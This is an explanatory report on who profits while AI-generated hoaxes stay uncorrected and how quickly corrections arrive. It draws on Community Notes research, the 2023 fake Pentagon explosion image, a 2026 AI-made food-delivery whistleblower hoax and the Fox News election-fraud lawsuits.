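# Who profits while an AI-generated hoax goes uncorrected, and what has sped corrections up

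## How a hoax earns money and why the timing of a correction matters

A hoax is a false claim, picture, recording or video that someone presents as real. Generative AI, software that produces text, images, sound or video on request, has made convincing hoaxes cheap to produce. A correction is any step that tells the audience the claim is false or takes it down, such as a fact-check, a note under the post, a retraction, an on-air clarification or a removal. It nearly always comes later than the hoax, because somebody has to notice the claim and check it first. The time to correction runs from the first post until the hoax's audience can see the correction, and during that time the hoax collects views just as a true post would. Those views are worth money to some people and political support to others, so both groups gain from a delay.

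### Who gains while a false post stays up

In early May 2026 a Facebook page called PH News Now, then about two weeks old, posted videos in which an AI-generated female news anchor told Filipino parents to register online for nonexistent school grants of 8,000 to 10,000 pesos. *Truth, a casualty in Meta’s content monetization program* (Docot, 2026) reports that six clips, each uploaded twice within four days, drew more than 1.5 million views and almost 11,000 shares.

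Meta, Facebook's owner, earns its money by showing advertisements among posts like these. Meta (2026) reported revenue of $64.6 billion for the third quarter of 2026, including $63.06 billion from advertising, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026). The number of advertisements shown rose by 10% over the year and their average price by 14%, which together account for nearly all of the 26% growth in advertising revenue. Meta is selling its users' attention to advertisers, and a fake anchor holds that attention as well as a real one.

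It is harder to say how much a single hoax adds to a platform's income. A parent who had never seen the fake anchor would probably have scrolled on to something else with an advertisement near it, so the platform gains only from the extra time the hoax keeps people on the app. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) gives a rough idea of what that time is worth. It describes an experiment on an Indian platform, which it calls TipTop, where researchers switched off some users' personalised feeds. Those users saw 27% fewer toxic posts but also used the app less. The paper estimates that switching off personalised feeds for everyone would cost the platform about 4 million rupees in advertising income in the first month. The experiment dealt with toxic posts rather than false ones, so it supports the general link between attention and income but doesn't give a figure for hoaxes.

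The person who posts a hoax can earn through revenue sharing, in which a platform pays account holders according to the views, replies or ad income their posts bring. X, formerly Twitter, ran one such scheme, *Creator Revenue Sharing*, until September 2026. It required, among other things, 5 million impressions (the number of times posts appear on someone's screen) within three months. Its replacement, the *Original Content Rewards Program*, pays every two weeks for views by X's paying subscribers, with a minimum payment of $30. Facebook also pays for reach, and Docot found at least five other pages that still had active monetization status although fact-checkers had flagged them repeatedly. Two of them had held that status since 2019.

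Payment by the view has attracted people who make videos as a business. Tani (2026), in *Paid actors, AI writing*, describes "ghost creators" whose nearly identical, sensational videos attacking Democrats reach millions of viewers. Stan (2026), in *AI “news” channels are flooding YouTube with blue-state doom*, found channels that go further and use AI to invent stories of collapse in Democratic-voting states.

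A news site that reports a viral hoax picture as real earns advertising money from the traffic, even though the story is false. It can earn more from an article debunking the picture. But publishing the false story can damage its reputation and, in some countries, make it liable for damages or fines.

Politicians and governments gain votes, donations or attention from hoaxes. Brookings, a research institute in Washington, argued in 2026 that Iran's government used AI-made images during its war with the United States and Israel to look stronger than it was and to wear down American support for the fighting. Such gains make a hoax hard to punish, because a donation made in anger at a fake video usually is not returned after a correction.

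### The steps of a correction

People have to notice the false post, check it and publish the finding, and then the platform has to attach the finding to the post or take the post down. Some of these steps take longer than others.

*Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (2025) looked at posts that later received a community note. Community Notes is X's system in which volunteers, and since September 2025 also AI programs, propose notes under posts, and X shows a note only when raters who usually disagree agree that it is helpful. The first reply with fact-checking content came after a median of six minutes. But 79% of ordinary posts, with no note and no request for one, also drew such a reply within two hours, so a platform could not act on these replies alone.

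Checking and writing take much longer. In the same study, the median note was created 9.7 hours after the post. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found that health claims typically took 10.4 hours to get a first note and another 7.2 hours of voting, while 87.9% of the notes never got enough votes for a verdict. Faster voting would therefore shorten only the smaller part of the typical wait for these claims. Across all topics, *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues, 2025) found an average of 65.7 hours from the post to the published note, though very late notes pull that average well above the typical wait. It also found that the longer the delay, the less likely raters were to reach agreement.

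Professional fact-checkers spend their time on the check itself, since they don't have to wait for a vote. VERA Files, the Philippine organisation that investigated the school-grant videos, sent them to a deepfake analysis unit in India and also studied the studio lighting and the anchor's intonation. Fact-checkers then publish their findings on their own websites, where few of the people who saw the hoax will look. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2017 study in which more than half of American adults had never visited a fact-checking site. Most of the audience will see the correction only once the platform puts it on the post, for instance as a fact-check label, a notice that fact-checkers have judged the claim false or misleading.

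*Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that 30.2% of displayed notes later disappeared as ratings shifted. In a crisis, every step is slower relative to the need, because people want information before anyone has reliable information. Brookings adds that a company can move its own staff to an emergency but cannot require volunteers to help.

### How much of the audience a late correction misses

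A post collects views quickly at first and then more and more slowly. Its half-life is the time in which it collects half of all the views it will ever get. If the decline is regular, half of the views are still to come after one half-life, a quarter after two, an eighth after three. With a delay of d hours and a half-life of h hours, the fraction still to come is 2^(−d/h), so the share of views that came before the correction is

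1 − 2^(−d/h)

Suppose a post has a half-life of 6 hours, meaning that half of its remaining views arrive every 6 hours. A correction after 15 hours, or 2.5 half-lives, misses about 82% of the views (1 − 2^(−2.5) ≈ 0.82), while a correction after 3 hours misses about 29%. Correcting an hour sooner makes the most difference when the delay is already short. Cutting the delay from 15 hours to 14 adds the correction to another 2% of the views, and cutting it from one hour to zero adds it to another 11%.

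A half-life of six hours is realistic for some kinds of content. Sargsyan, Dutta and Pfeffer (2025), in *Half-life of Youtube News Videos*, tracked 48,406 news videos from 75 countries and found a median half-life of 6 hours. They counted only views from the first 24 hours, so the half-life over a video's whole life must be longer. For posts on X that received notes, Chuai and colleagues (2024) found an average half-life of 6.25 hours, counting reposts instead of views. Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan (2023), in *The Half-Life of a Tweet*, estimated a much shorter median of about 80 minutes for ordinary tweets. Posts that attract a fact-check tend to be ones that spread widely, which may explain part of the difference.

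| Delay before the correction | Views already gone, half-life 6 hours | Views already gone, half-life 80 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 11% | 41% |
| 3 hours | 29% | 79% |
| 6 hours | 50% | 96% |
| 15 hours | 82% | nearly 100% |

The formula slightly underestimates how much of a post's spread a late correction can still affect. *Collaboratively adding context to social media posts* (2024) found that tweets collected half of their retweets within 5 hours and 80% within 16. With a half-life of 5 hours, the formula would predict 89% within 16. Real posts have a longer tail, so a correction that arrives after 16 hours can still affect about a fifth of the spread instead of a tenth. Median delays on X are somewhere between 14 and 18 hours, so that tail is most of what a typical note can still affect.

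### The penalty that would make a hoax a losing bet

Someone who posts hoaxes for money faces a simple sum. Let E be what a false post earns, p the probability that the platform catches it and takes the earnings away, and S any further penalty. With probability 1 − p the poster keeps E. With probability p the poster keeps nothing and also pays S. On average the post brings in (1 − p)E − pS, which stays above zero as long as

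S < E(1 − p)/p

If the platform catches half of all false posts, a penalty equal to the earnings wipes out the profit. If it catches one in ten, the penalty must exceed nine times the earnings, and if it catches one in a hundred, 99 times.

Some high-profile falsehoods are detected roughly one time in ten. *The trust-consensus paradox* (de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld, 2025), an analysis for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, covers 50 widely seen posts with false or harmful claims about the 2024 hurricanes Helene and Milton. Together the posts had over 111 million views, and 10% of them carried a visible note. Among 50 posts with false claims about the identity of the man who shot at Donald Trump in July 2024, just over 20% had one. At the higher rate, the necessary penalty falls to just under four times the earnings, so doubling the chance of detection more than halves the fine.

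Withholding payment for a false post does not by itself raise S, the penalty in the formula, above zero. Under its current terms X pays nothing for a post that has a helpful community note or contains misleading content, so a poster who expects a note on one false post in ten can still expect 90% of the money. X can also remove an account from the programme, and the future income the poster loses counts towards S. Because X pays every two weeks, a note that appears on the third day, after nearly all the readers have gone, can still stop the payment.

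This calculation is simplified. In practice, p is the product of two probabilities, the chance that somebody flags the post and the chance that the flag stops the money. The Philippine pages kept their monetization status through repeated flags, which suggests that the second probability can be very low even when the first is high. The calculation also ignores the cost of making the hoax. As AI pushes that cost towards zero, hoaxes that would once have earned too little to justify the effort become worth posting.

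The calculation also assumes that someone can take the earnings back. Votes can't be taken back, and donations rarely are. A politician who keeps the gain E even when penalized has an average return of E − pS, so the penalty S must exceed E/p to make that return negative. If the chance of a penalty is one in ten, S must be more than ten times the gain, instead of the nine times needed if the gain could be taken back.

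### Faster corrections, less spread, fewer hoaxes

An incentive may make corrections arrive sooner, reduce the spread of corrected posts, or lead people to post fewer falsehoods. Each effect needs its own measurement: hours of delay for the first, views and reposts after the correction for the second, and the later output of the accounts concerned for the third. In public debate, people often treat success at one as success at all three.

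There is good evidence that corrections slow the spread of posts. Chuai and colleagues (2024) compared X posts that displayed a Community Note with similar posts whose notes never appeared, and found that displaying a note cut later reposts by 62% on average. Notes that appeared 4 to 8 hours after the post cut them by 68%, and notes that appeared after 20 to 24 hours cut them by 46%. A quick correction therefore appears while more of the audience is still to come, and it also prevents a larger share of later reposts.

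Community notes reduce a post's views much less than its reposts. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) followed 40,078 posts and compared each noted post with an artificial twin built from similar posts without notes. After a note appeared, reposts fell by 46.1% but views by only 13.5%. Over the whole life of the post, views fell by 5.5%, which implies that about 41% of them were still to come when the note arrived. X leaves a noted post up and keeps showing it in the feed. Removing the post when the note appeared would have prevented all of those remaining views.

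Corrections seem to do little to discourage the people who post falsehoods. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (Chuai, Renault and colleagues, 2026) tracked 19,854 accounts on X for four weeks before and after a note. In the main comparison, the number of original posts fell by 0.1%, with a margin of under 3% either way, so a large effect is unlikely. The quarter of accounts that had posted the most misleading material before the note increased their posting by 10.2% afterwards. The comparison considered traits such as followers, verified status, account age and political leaning, but not whether X was paying the account, so it doesn't show how losing income would affect posting.

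Faster corrections and fewer hoaxes don't necessarily go together. A fine might push a platform to remove false posts within hours while the same people keep posting them. Losing payment might lead people to post fewer hoaxes, but the remaining ones could stay uncorrected for as long as before.

### Profiting from a delay and causing one

A platform profits from a delayed correction whenever it earns income from views of the hoax before the correction. This is easy to establish and true of nearly every platform that relies on advertising. But it is little evidence that the platform caused the delay, meaning that someone there did something, or knowingly declined to do something, that made the correction later. Falsehoods can spread and corrections can lag without anyone wanting either.

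X's ranking of posts can favor falsehood even if nobody prefers it, because the score has no term for truth. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, studied the code that X published in 2023. For each post, the system predicts how likely a user is to like, repost or reply, multiplies each probability by a weight, and adds up the results. A reply counted 13.5, a repost 1 and a like 0.5. A post with a 4% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a repost scores 0.03, about the same as a post with a 0.22% chance of a reply and no other reaction. Likes and reposts can therefore make up for a lack of replies, and posts that link to unreliable sources depend more on them. Replies made up 33.0% of the engagement with those posts, against 46.4% for posts that link to reliable sources and have the same total engagement.

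Li and Gao rebuilt the system as a simulation and tested changes to it. New weights did little or made matters worse. A threshold that held a post back until it was likely to draw replies shifted exposure away from the unreliable sources without reducing engagement. These results come from a simulation, not X's live feed, and the simulation judged posts by the websites they linked to, so the findings apply only indirectly to an AI-made picture with no link.

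The wait for agreement in Community Notes likewise results from a safeguard. De la Fuente and colleagues point out that the requirements that slow a note down also protect it from organised voting. A company may keep such a rule for honest reasons and still earn advertising money before the raters agree.

Some posters deliberately delay corrections by asking their followers to vote down the notes that carry them. After a note appeared on a claim that Hurricane Milton was a "manufactured weather event", an influencer asked their more than 100,000 followers to vote it down. Within an hour the note received a surge of "unhelpful" ratings, and it then disappeared. The American commentator Jackson Hinkle made such appeals 24 times in 2024. Half of the posts whose notes he targeted no longer show one, although de la Fuente and colleagues caution that the cause is hard to determine in each case.

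The most direct proof that a platform chose to correct hoaxes slowly would be an internal record showing that managers had a faster method, knew how much income it would cost, and rejected it. Meta's own estimates of its revenue from fraudulent advertising therefore matter a great deal in the dispute over deepfake investment ads. Comparisons can also help. If a company corrects the same sort of hoax within hours in a country that fines it but takes days in a country that does not, it has a weak case for blaming a lack of technical means. The same is true if a platform is consistently slower to act on accounts that earn it more.

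A policy change with a known date is weaker evidence, but still useful. In 2025 Nieman Lab, a Harvard publication on journalism, reported that Meta was ending its work with American fact-checkers and removing or scaling back automated systems that reduced the spread of false posts, while revamping a programme that pays bonuses for popular posts. Its example was a false claim that the US immigration agency ICE paid cash bounties for tips. Facebook had labelled the posts after fact-checkers debunked the claim, but under the new arrangement a page that spread something similar could earn a bonus for it. Meta certainly chose to loosen its limits on false posts, but showing that it did so to gain views would require evidence of the discussions before the decision.

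## The fake Pentagon explosion picture of 2023 and the news outlets that repeated it

On the morning of 22 May 2023, a picture of black smoke beside a white building spread on Twitter (now X), captioned as an explosion at or near the Pentagon. There had been no explosion, and the picture was probably AI-generated. Local officials denied the claim about two hours after it appeared, far sooner than a typical Community Note, but a television channel in India left its report uncorrected for another hour.

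### The morning of 22 May

Saliba (2023), in *How verified accounts helped make fake images of a Pentagon explosion*, dates one early post to about 8:42 a.m. Eastern time. It came from an account that called itself a news organisation and had a blue check mark, which by then anyone could buy. Larger accounts then repeated the claim, including the finance account ZeroHedge and Bloomberg Feed, which also had a check mark but no connection with Bloomberg News. The Russian state broadcaster RT posted it too, and Gizmodo reported that more than 38,000 people viewed RT's post.

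The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell about 80 points between 10:06 and 10:10 a.m. New York time and had fully recovered by 10:13, according to NBC Palm Springs' *Verified Twitter accounts share fake image of explosion near Pentagon causing confusion* (2023). TRT World reported that the broader S&P 500 index fell 0.29%. The picture may not have caused the drop. Snopes, a fact-checking site, wrote only that the market "happened to fall" four minutes after a prominent account posted the claim.

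*Based on AI-Generated Image, News Outlets Falsely Report 'Blast' Near Pentagon* (Ahmed, 2023) reports that the Indian news channel Republic TV showed the picture at around 7:45 p.m. in India. That was 10:15 a.m. in Washington, so the New York market had probably recovered before Republic's viewers heard of any explosion. According to Newslaundry's *Is it real or is it AI?* (2023), the anchor cited RT and told viewers, "We do not have any official information about the cause of the blast," although no blast had happened. The channel also interviewed an international affairs expert about the supposed blast. BOOM, an Indian fact-checking site, found that Zee News, Times Now Navbharat, First India News and News18 MP also ran the claim.

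The number in a tweet's address encodes when it was posted, so the corrections can be timed closely. The Arlington County Fire Department, which serves the Pentagon, tweeted its denial at 10:27 a.m. The statement, issued jointly with the Pentagon's police, said there was "no immediate danger or hazards to the public" (quoted in Michigan Public, *Fake viral images of an explosion at the Pentagon*, 2023). By 10:47 a Twitter user had noticed that RT's post was gone. Gizmodo wrote that RT took hours to delete it, which can be right only if RT had posted the claim before nine. ZeroHedge deleted its tweet and said the photo had been confirmed as fake.

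Republic withdrew its report in a tweet at 11:31 a.m., about 76 minutes after the broadcast and 64 minutes after the denial. "RT has deleted the post and Republic has pulled back the newsbreak," it said. It did not say that the explosion never happened or that the picture was fake, and people who had watched the report on television may never have seen the tweet. Zee News and Times Now Navbharat deleted their reports, according to The Quint's *Media Outlets Share AI-Generated Image as a Real Explosion Near USA's Pentagon*. Deleting a false report does not inform people who have already read it that it was wrong.

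The accounts that spread the picture gained attention but not yet money from Twitter, which had not made its first revenue-sharing payments. Alt News' *News outlets show AI generated image, falsely report blast near Pentagon, USA* reported that Twitter suspended Bloomberg Feed.

### Why the denial and the market recovery came so quickly

The fire department could rule out the claim without analysing the picture, because its own crews would have gone to a fire at the Pentagon. Twitter had also marked the department's account as belonging to a government body, which helped readers tell it from an impostor when a blue check mark was little proof of identity.

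Outsiders could also check the claim fairly easily. Nick Waters, a researcher at the investigative group Bellingcat, pointed to a fence that melted into the crowd barriers and to the lack of any other pictures or witnesses, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How a fake AI photo of a Pentagon blast went viral* (2023). An explosion at such a prominent building would have produced dozens of pictures and witnesses. Kertscher, of the fact-checking site PolitiFact, noted that the building in the picture was rectangular and wasn't the Pentagon.

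Kertscher also wrote that local authorities debunked the report within 20 minutes. That fits the time since the market dip began, 21 minutes before the denial, but not the time since the 8:42 post, 105 minutes before it. An ordinary tweet gets half its views in 80 minutes, which implies about 17% after 21 minutes and about 60% after 105. The denial therefore came early for the posts that mattered most, but it appeared on the fire department's own account, not under the false posts.

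Unlike ordinary readers, traders could make money by quickly working out that the picture was fake and buying during the dip. An investor who sold $1 million of shares at the bottom of a 0.29% dip and bought them back after the recovery lost about $2,900, and the buyer on the other side gained that amount. People who debunk hoaxes usually earn nothing for it. If the picture did cause the dip, traders corrected the error 14 minutes before the fire department's denial. TRT World credits the recovery to debunking by reliable news sources, but the denial came too late to explain it. Doubts that people like Waters had raised on Twitter may have been enough.

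### What a news site gains by publishing first

Republic could have waited for an official statement, but a rival might then have had the story first. The best evidence on how news sites handle that choice predates generative AI. *Lies, Damn Lies, and Viral Content* (Silverman, 2015), a report for the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University, tracked how the online press covered rumors in autumn 2014. Silverman's team collected 1,660 articles about 113 rumors and hand-coded whether each headline and each body text called the rumor true, called it false or merely repeated it. Software then rechecked many of the articles for changes and counted how often people shared them.

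Most articles repeated a claim without adding any reporting. Interest was greatest while a claim was new and might still be true, so a site that waited to check lost most of its potential readers. BuzzFeed's article about a Florida woman who said she had had a third breast implanted drew over 30,000 shares while her claim was unverified. Two later versions that called it a hoax together drew just over 5,000. At *New York* magazine, the unverified claim drew over 9,000 shares and the debunking drew 25. Ryan Grim, then Washington bureau chief of *The Huffington Post*, had told *The New York Times* that when a story proves false, "you still got those views."

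Silverman also checked whether outlets returned to a story once the truth was known. He took six claims that were settled during the study and looked for an update or new article from every outlet that had covered them.

| Claim | Outcome | Outlets that covered it | Outlets that followed up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass grave in Mexico held missing students | False | 14 | 5 |
| Woman had a third breast implanted | False | 22 | 19 |
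| Batmobile stolen from a film set | False | 11 | 6 |
| ISIS fighters caught at the US–Mexico border | False | 10 | 2 |
| ISIS captured a US weapons drop | True | 13 | 7 |
| Hewlett-Packard to split in two | True | 10 | 10 |

Across the six claims, 49 of 80 outlets followed up, or 61%. The rate was 56% for the four false claims and 74% for the two true ones, but six claims are too few to make much of that gap, and Silverman warns that his sample does not represent the news industry as a whole. The Mexican claim took nine days to settle, and by then most outlets had moved on. Officials refuted the border story within a day, yet *Fox News*, *Newsmax* and six others never returned to it, and Silverman suspects that partisanship played a part. Every outlet followed up on the Hewlett-Packard claim, where investors stood to gain or lose money depending on the answer, much as investors did on the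 morning of the Pentagon picture.

Debunking can draw readers too. *The Atlantic* sorted real from fake pictures of Hurricane Sandy in 2012, and the journalist who led the work called it by far his most popular piece. In 2014, 16 articles debunked a joke picture of a pumpkin-spice condom, while only four had repeated the rumor, and people shared the story more after the manufacturer denied it. The denial had come within hours, and the story was still funny once everyone knew it was false. Debunking did worse against fabricated news. A site called Huzlers got about 840,000 shares and other reactions for a claim that the Earth would go dark for six days, while seven articles debunking it got about 127,000 in total.

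### What a retraction costs the outlet

An outlet that corrects itself can lose readers' trust as well as traffic. Freitag, Gochee and colleagues (2023), in *The Corrections Dilemma*, tested how corrections affect that trust. They showed 2,862 Americans, recruited online, a mock Twitter feed with a post from the Canadian broadcaster CBC saying that a man had left Toronto to become an executioner for the jihadist group ISIS. The CBC and *The New York Times* had both retracted real stories based on this man's account. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to a second feed containing a retraction by the CBC, a post by an outside critic questioning the story, both, or neither.

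Before and after the second feed, participants rated on four-point scales how accurate the claim was and how much they trusted the CBC. The table gives the change compared with people who saw neither message. A positive number in the middle column means people's beliefs came closer to the truth.

| Message seen | Accuracy of belief | Trust in the outlet |
|---|---|---|
| Outlet's retraction | +0.86 | −0.11 |
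| Outside criticism | +0.16 | −0.06 |
| Both, retraction first | +0.68 | −0.17 |
| Both, criticism first | +0.57 | −0.14 |

Among people who saw neither outside criticism nor a retraction, 63.3% still thought the claim somewhat or very accurate, compared with 53.2% of those who saw outside criticism and 19.0% of those who saw a retraction. Measured in standard deviations, which allow comparison across different scales, the retraction improved beliefs by 0.91 and lowered trust in the outlet by 0.12. The effect on beliefs was therefore more than seven times the effect on trust, but the outlet loses trust for a benefit that goes to its readers.

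Brendan Nyhan, who co-wrote the study, told Nieman Lab that an outlet that stays silent is "going to take the hit anyway", because somebody else will expose the error. His experiment only partly supports this. Outside criticism did lower trust, but a retraction on top of it lowered trust by a further 0.08 to 0.11 points, so outlets kept more trust by staying silent even after a critic had spoken up. Admitting the error before the critic raised it, rather than after, made no measurable difference to trust.

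That result may not hold for every outlet. The critic in the experiment only asked questions, and proof that a story was false might damage trust more. Most of the participants were unfamiliar with the CBC. The researchers measured trust immediately after the second feed, so they couldn't tell what happens when readers learn months later that an outlet knew of its mistake and kept quiet.

Journalists seem to lose trust even when they correct somebody else's falsehood. PsyPost's *People trust journalists less when they debunk misinformation* describes two studies in which participants distrusted journalists more for debunking a false claim than for confirming a true one.

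### AI hoaxes that reached newsrooms in 2026

In early January 2026, an anonymous Reddit user claimed to be a software engineer at a large food-delivery company. The user wrote that the company gave its drivers a "desperation score" and kept better-paid orders from those who most needed work. The post received 86,000 upvotes, and a screenshot on X drew more than 36 million views. Local and national outlets covered the story. SanDiegoVille's *A Viral Reddit Confession Has Sparked A DoorDash Boycott And Reignited Fears* (2026) called the allegations unverified but led with the outrage and the calls for a boycott.

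In Platformer's *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit*, the technology journalist Casey Newton describes how he nearly fell for the hoax. He wrote to the poster, who answered within nine minutes and soon sent a photo of an Uber Eats employee badge. The next day the poster sent an 18-page "confidential" report full of charts and formulas, which fooled Newton at first. The poster said other reporters had the document too and asked when Newton would publish. Newton then put the badge into Gemini, Google's AI model, which can detect an invisible watermark in pictures made with Google's software, and it found one. When Newton asked for a name and a LinkedIn profile, the poster ended the conversation. A former ridesharing engineer also found mistakes in the report.

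*Platformer*, *The Verge* and the newsletter *Hard Reset* all exposed the hoax, about four days after the Reddit post according to *The Verge*, as quoted in Slashdot's *Viral Reddit Post About Food Delivery Apps Was an AI Scam*. The Pentagon claim had been easier to settle because it named a place people could check and drew a credible denial. The Reddit post named no company. DoorDash's chief executive, Tony Xu, denied on 3 January that it described his firm, but a company accused of cheating its drivers would deny it in any case. Alexios Mantzarlis, who co-writes a newsletter on digital deception, told Newton that time spent on such a fake is time a reporter doesn't spend on real leads. Checking an 18-page report still takes a person a day or more, though a hoaxer can now produce one in minutes.

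*Platformer* earned something from its debunk, because the issue carried a paid message from a sponsor. There is no public count of the readers the debunk brought in, so its audience can't be compared with the screenshot's 36 million views.

Some outlets left the false version uncorrected after the post was debunked. On the morning of 6 January, *Fortune* published Pringle's (2026) *DoorDash’s CEO blasts ‘appalling’ claim*, which reported Xu's anger at the allegations. Its third paragraph said that *Platformer* had declared the post a hoax, but called the post's legitimacy "up for debate". The headline didn't mention a hoax and was unchanged in November. Silverman had found a similar mismatch between headline and text in 13% of the articles he studied. Pixel Envy's *A Viral Reddit Post About Food Delivery Apps Was an A.I. Scam* noted that *The Verge*, which had debunked the post, still had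 an earlier item online asking readers which company the post was about.

A fact-check can also spread a fake. In October 2026 the American news site *Axios* tried to debunk a claim that a Somali candidate had spoken in front of an upside-down American flag. According to an opinion column, *Axios Whiffs as it Debunks Flag Claim with A.I. ‘Proof’* (Slager, 2026), the site offered an AI-made picture as evidence. Newsrooms now make mistakes with AI often enough that Tobitt (2026) keeps a running list, *AI in journalism*, for the trade publication *Press Gazette*.

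### Whether outlets delay corrections on purpose

There is no evidence that any newsroom held back a correction of these hoaxes to keep attracting readers. Silverman attributes the missing follow-ups to neglect. A writer who has put little work into repeating a rumor has little reason to return to it once it has drawn its readers. Neglect is enough to explain why *The Verge* left its old item online, and perhaps why Republic took an hour to act on a public denial.

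*Fortune* comes closest to having made a deliberate choice, since its reporter knew of the debunking and the article still treated the question as open. But we can't tell from the article whether she doubted *Platformer*'s findings or an editor wanted a livelier story. Only internal messages would settle that, and newsrooms seldom release them unless a lawsuit forces them to, as one did at Fox News.

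## False election-fraud claims on US television and the defamation suits that followed

In the weeks after the US presidential election of 3 November 2020, hosts and guests on Fox News, its sister channel Fox Business and the smaller conservative network Newsmax told viewers that voting technology from two companies, Dominion and Smartmatic, had been used to steal the election from Donald Trump. Both companies later sued for defamation. AI played no part in these claims, but the lawsuits forced Fox to hand over internal messages that show what people there were thinking while the false claims stayed uncorrected.

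### Five weeks from claim to correction

Dominion's voting machines served 28 states in the 2020 election, according to *US Dominion, Inc. v. Fox News Network, LLC* (2023), Judge Eric Davis's pretrial ruling in Delaware Superior Court. On Sunday 8 November, the day after news organisations declared Joe Biden the winner, Maria Bartiromo's Fox News show featured Sidney Powell, a lawyer trying to overturn the result. Dominion told the court that Powell had sent Bartiromo only one email beforehand. The email's anonymous author said that Dominion machines flipped votes, that she had visions and that she had been "internally decapitated".

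On 12 November Trump's lawyer Rudy Giuliani said on Fox Business's *Lou Dobbs Tonight* that Venezuelans close to the dictator Hugo Chávez had formed Smartmatic to fix elections, and that the company owned Dominion. Smartmatic (2020) later replied in a letter to Fox that it had been founded in Florida, competed with Dominion and had worked only in Los Angeles County that year.

Dominion began emailing rebuttals to Fox's reporters and producers on 12 November, eventually sending more than 3,600 emails, and sent Fox's general counsel a six-page letter on 20 November. The public did not know about these messages, and a month later the *Associated Press* reported that Dominion had not targeted any news organisation. Smartmatic first wrote to Fox on 10 December, demanding a full retraction "with the same intensity and level of coverage" as the original claims. It also told Fox to preserve its records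 and gave notice of possible legal claims.

| | Claims about Dominion | Claims about Smartmatic |
|---|---|---|
| First claim on Fox | 8 November | 12 November |
| Formal letter to Fox | 20 November | 10 December |
| Days from claim to letter | 12 | 28 |
| On-air correction | No retraction | 18 December |
| Days from letter to correction | – | 8 |

Fox's correction was a taped interview of nearly two minutes, which ran on Dobbs's show and then on Jeanine Pirro's and Bartiromo's. According to the Associated Press' *Fox, Newsmax shoot down their own aired claims on election* (2020), an offscreen voice questioned Eddie Perez, a voting-technology expert, who said he had seen no evidence that Smartmatic's software had altered votes. Nobody said that the shows had aired the false claims. Bartiromo told viewers afterwards, "We will keep investigating."

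Smartmatic sent similar letters to Newsmax and One America News Network, another pro-Trump channel, First Amendment Watch reported. Newsmax posted a statement on its website the following weekend, according to The Daily Beast, and read it on air on Monday 21 December. In it, Newsmax said nobody had offered evidence that either company's software manipulated votes. But the host introduced it as a clarification and said Newsmax had "not reported as true certain claims", according to Talking Points Memo's *Newsmax Runs Away From Its Election Conspiracy Coverage Like A Scalded Dog*. One America News had not answered the *Associated Press*'s request for comment by then.

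### What people at Fox wrote about their viewers

Fox had been the first network to call Arizona for Biden, and many viewers resented it. Its prime-time audience fell 35%, from an average of 5.35 million before the election to 3.46 million by 15 November, though the ruling gives the drop as 37%. Newsmax's prime-time audience tripled over the same period, from 129,000 to 412,000. Newsmax gained only about 15% as many viewers as Fox lost, and some of Fox's loss would have happened anyway because news audiences shrink after elections. People at Fox still treated Newsmax as a serious threat. Raj Shah, who ran the parent company's brand protection unit, warned that core viewers' opinions of Fox would soon be "underwater".

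Several people wrote privately that the claims were false. Tucker Carlson, a prime-time host, told his colleague Laura Ingraham on 19 November, "Sidney Powell is lying by the way. I caught her." Ingraham answered that Powell was "a complete nut". A week earlier, after a Fox reporter fact-checked one of Trump's tweets about Dominion, Carlson had asked another host, Sean Hannity, to help get her fired, saying, "It's measurably hurting the company."

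Others wrote about the claims' appeal to viewers. Dobbs called any day with Powell or Giuliani on the show "guaranteed gold". Hannity's senior producer wrote that the show's best minutes of the previous week had been "on the voting irregularities". Bartiromo's booking producer told her that viewers did not want to hear about a peaceful transition.

A message of 5 January 2021 comes closest to showing that Fox held back the truth to keep viewers. Rupert Murdoch, chairman of the parent company, passed on a suggestion that the three prime-time hosts say the election was over and Biden had won. Suzanne Scott, Fox News's chief executive, forwarded it to a colleague, commenting that "we need to be careful about using the shows and pissing off the viewers". She was discussing the election result rather than the voting machines, but she could have informed millions of people quickly and was cautious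 because of how they would react.

Some people at Fox may have believed the fraud claims. Bartiromo texted on 20 November that "This was fraud", and Dobbs testified that he still believed the election was stolen. Fox also told the court that ratings "did not drive revenues", since most of its income comes from fees that television providers pay regardless of audience size. That weakens the claim that Fox aired the falsehoods for immediate profit, but its executives did worry about the audience. Lachlan Murdoch, the parent company's chief executive, testified that the falling ratings would keep him awake at night.

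### Whether the letters caused the corrections

Fox's own research department, which staff call the Brainroom, finished a fact-check on 13 November, five days after Powell's appearance with Bartiromo. It called claims that Dominion had switched or deleted votes "100% false". The fact-check stayed inside the company while Fox went on airing the claims.

Fox gave the court another reason for the delay, saying that employees were waiting for evidence and that mid-December, when the result would be formally verified, was a reasonable time to stop waiting. The Electoral College voted on 14 December, four days before the correction, and judges had dismissed all of Powell's lawsuits by 9 December. On dates alone, either the letter or the official result could have prompted the correction.

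The content of the correction suggests that Smartmatic's letter prompted it, rather than the official result. If Fox had been responding to the result, it would have had at least as much reason to correct the claims about Dominion, which its own researchers had rejected in November. But the segment focused on Smartmatic and mentioned Dominion only to say that the two companies had no apparent business relationship. It ran on three shows whose broadcasts Smartmatic had cited in its letter. Two Fox staff members told NPR that the segment was an effort to appease Smartmatic (WUSF, 2020). Perez, the expert interviewed, told NPR he was surprised when the interview ended without questions about the wider claims.

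Dominion's experience also suggests that information alone did little. By the time Smartmatic wrote, Dominion had sent thousands of emails and a letter that, according to the ruling, set the allegations straight. The ruling's description of that letter includes no threat to sue. Smartmatic combined its evidence with a threat and got a segment in eight days. This comparison covers only two companies, but Newsmax's statement, which followed a similar letter, supports the same conclusion.

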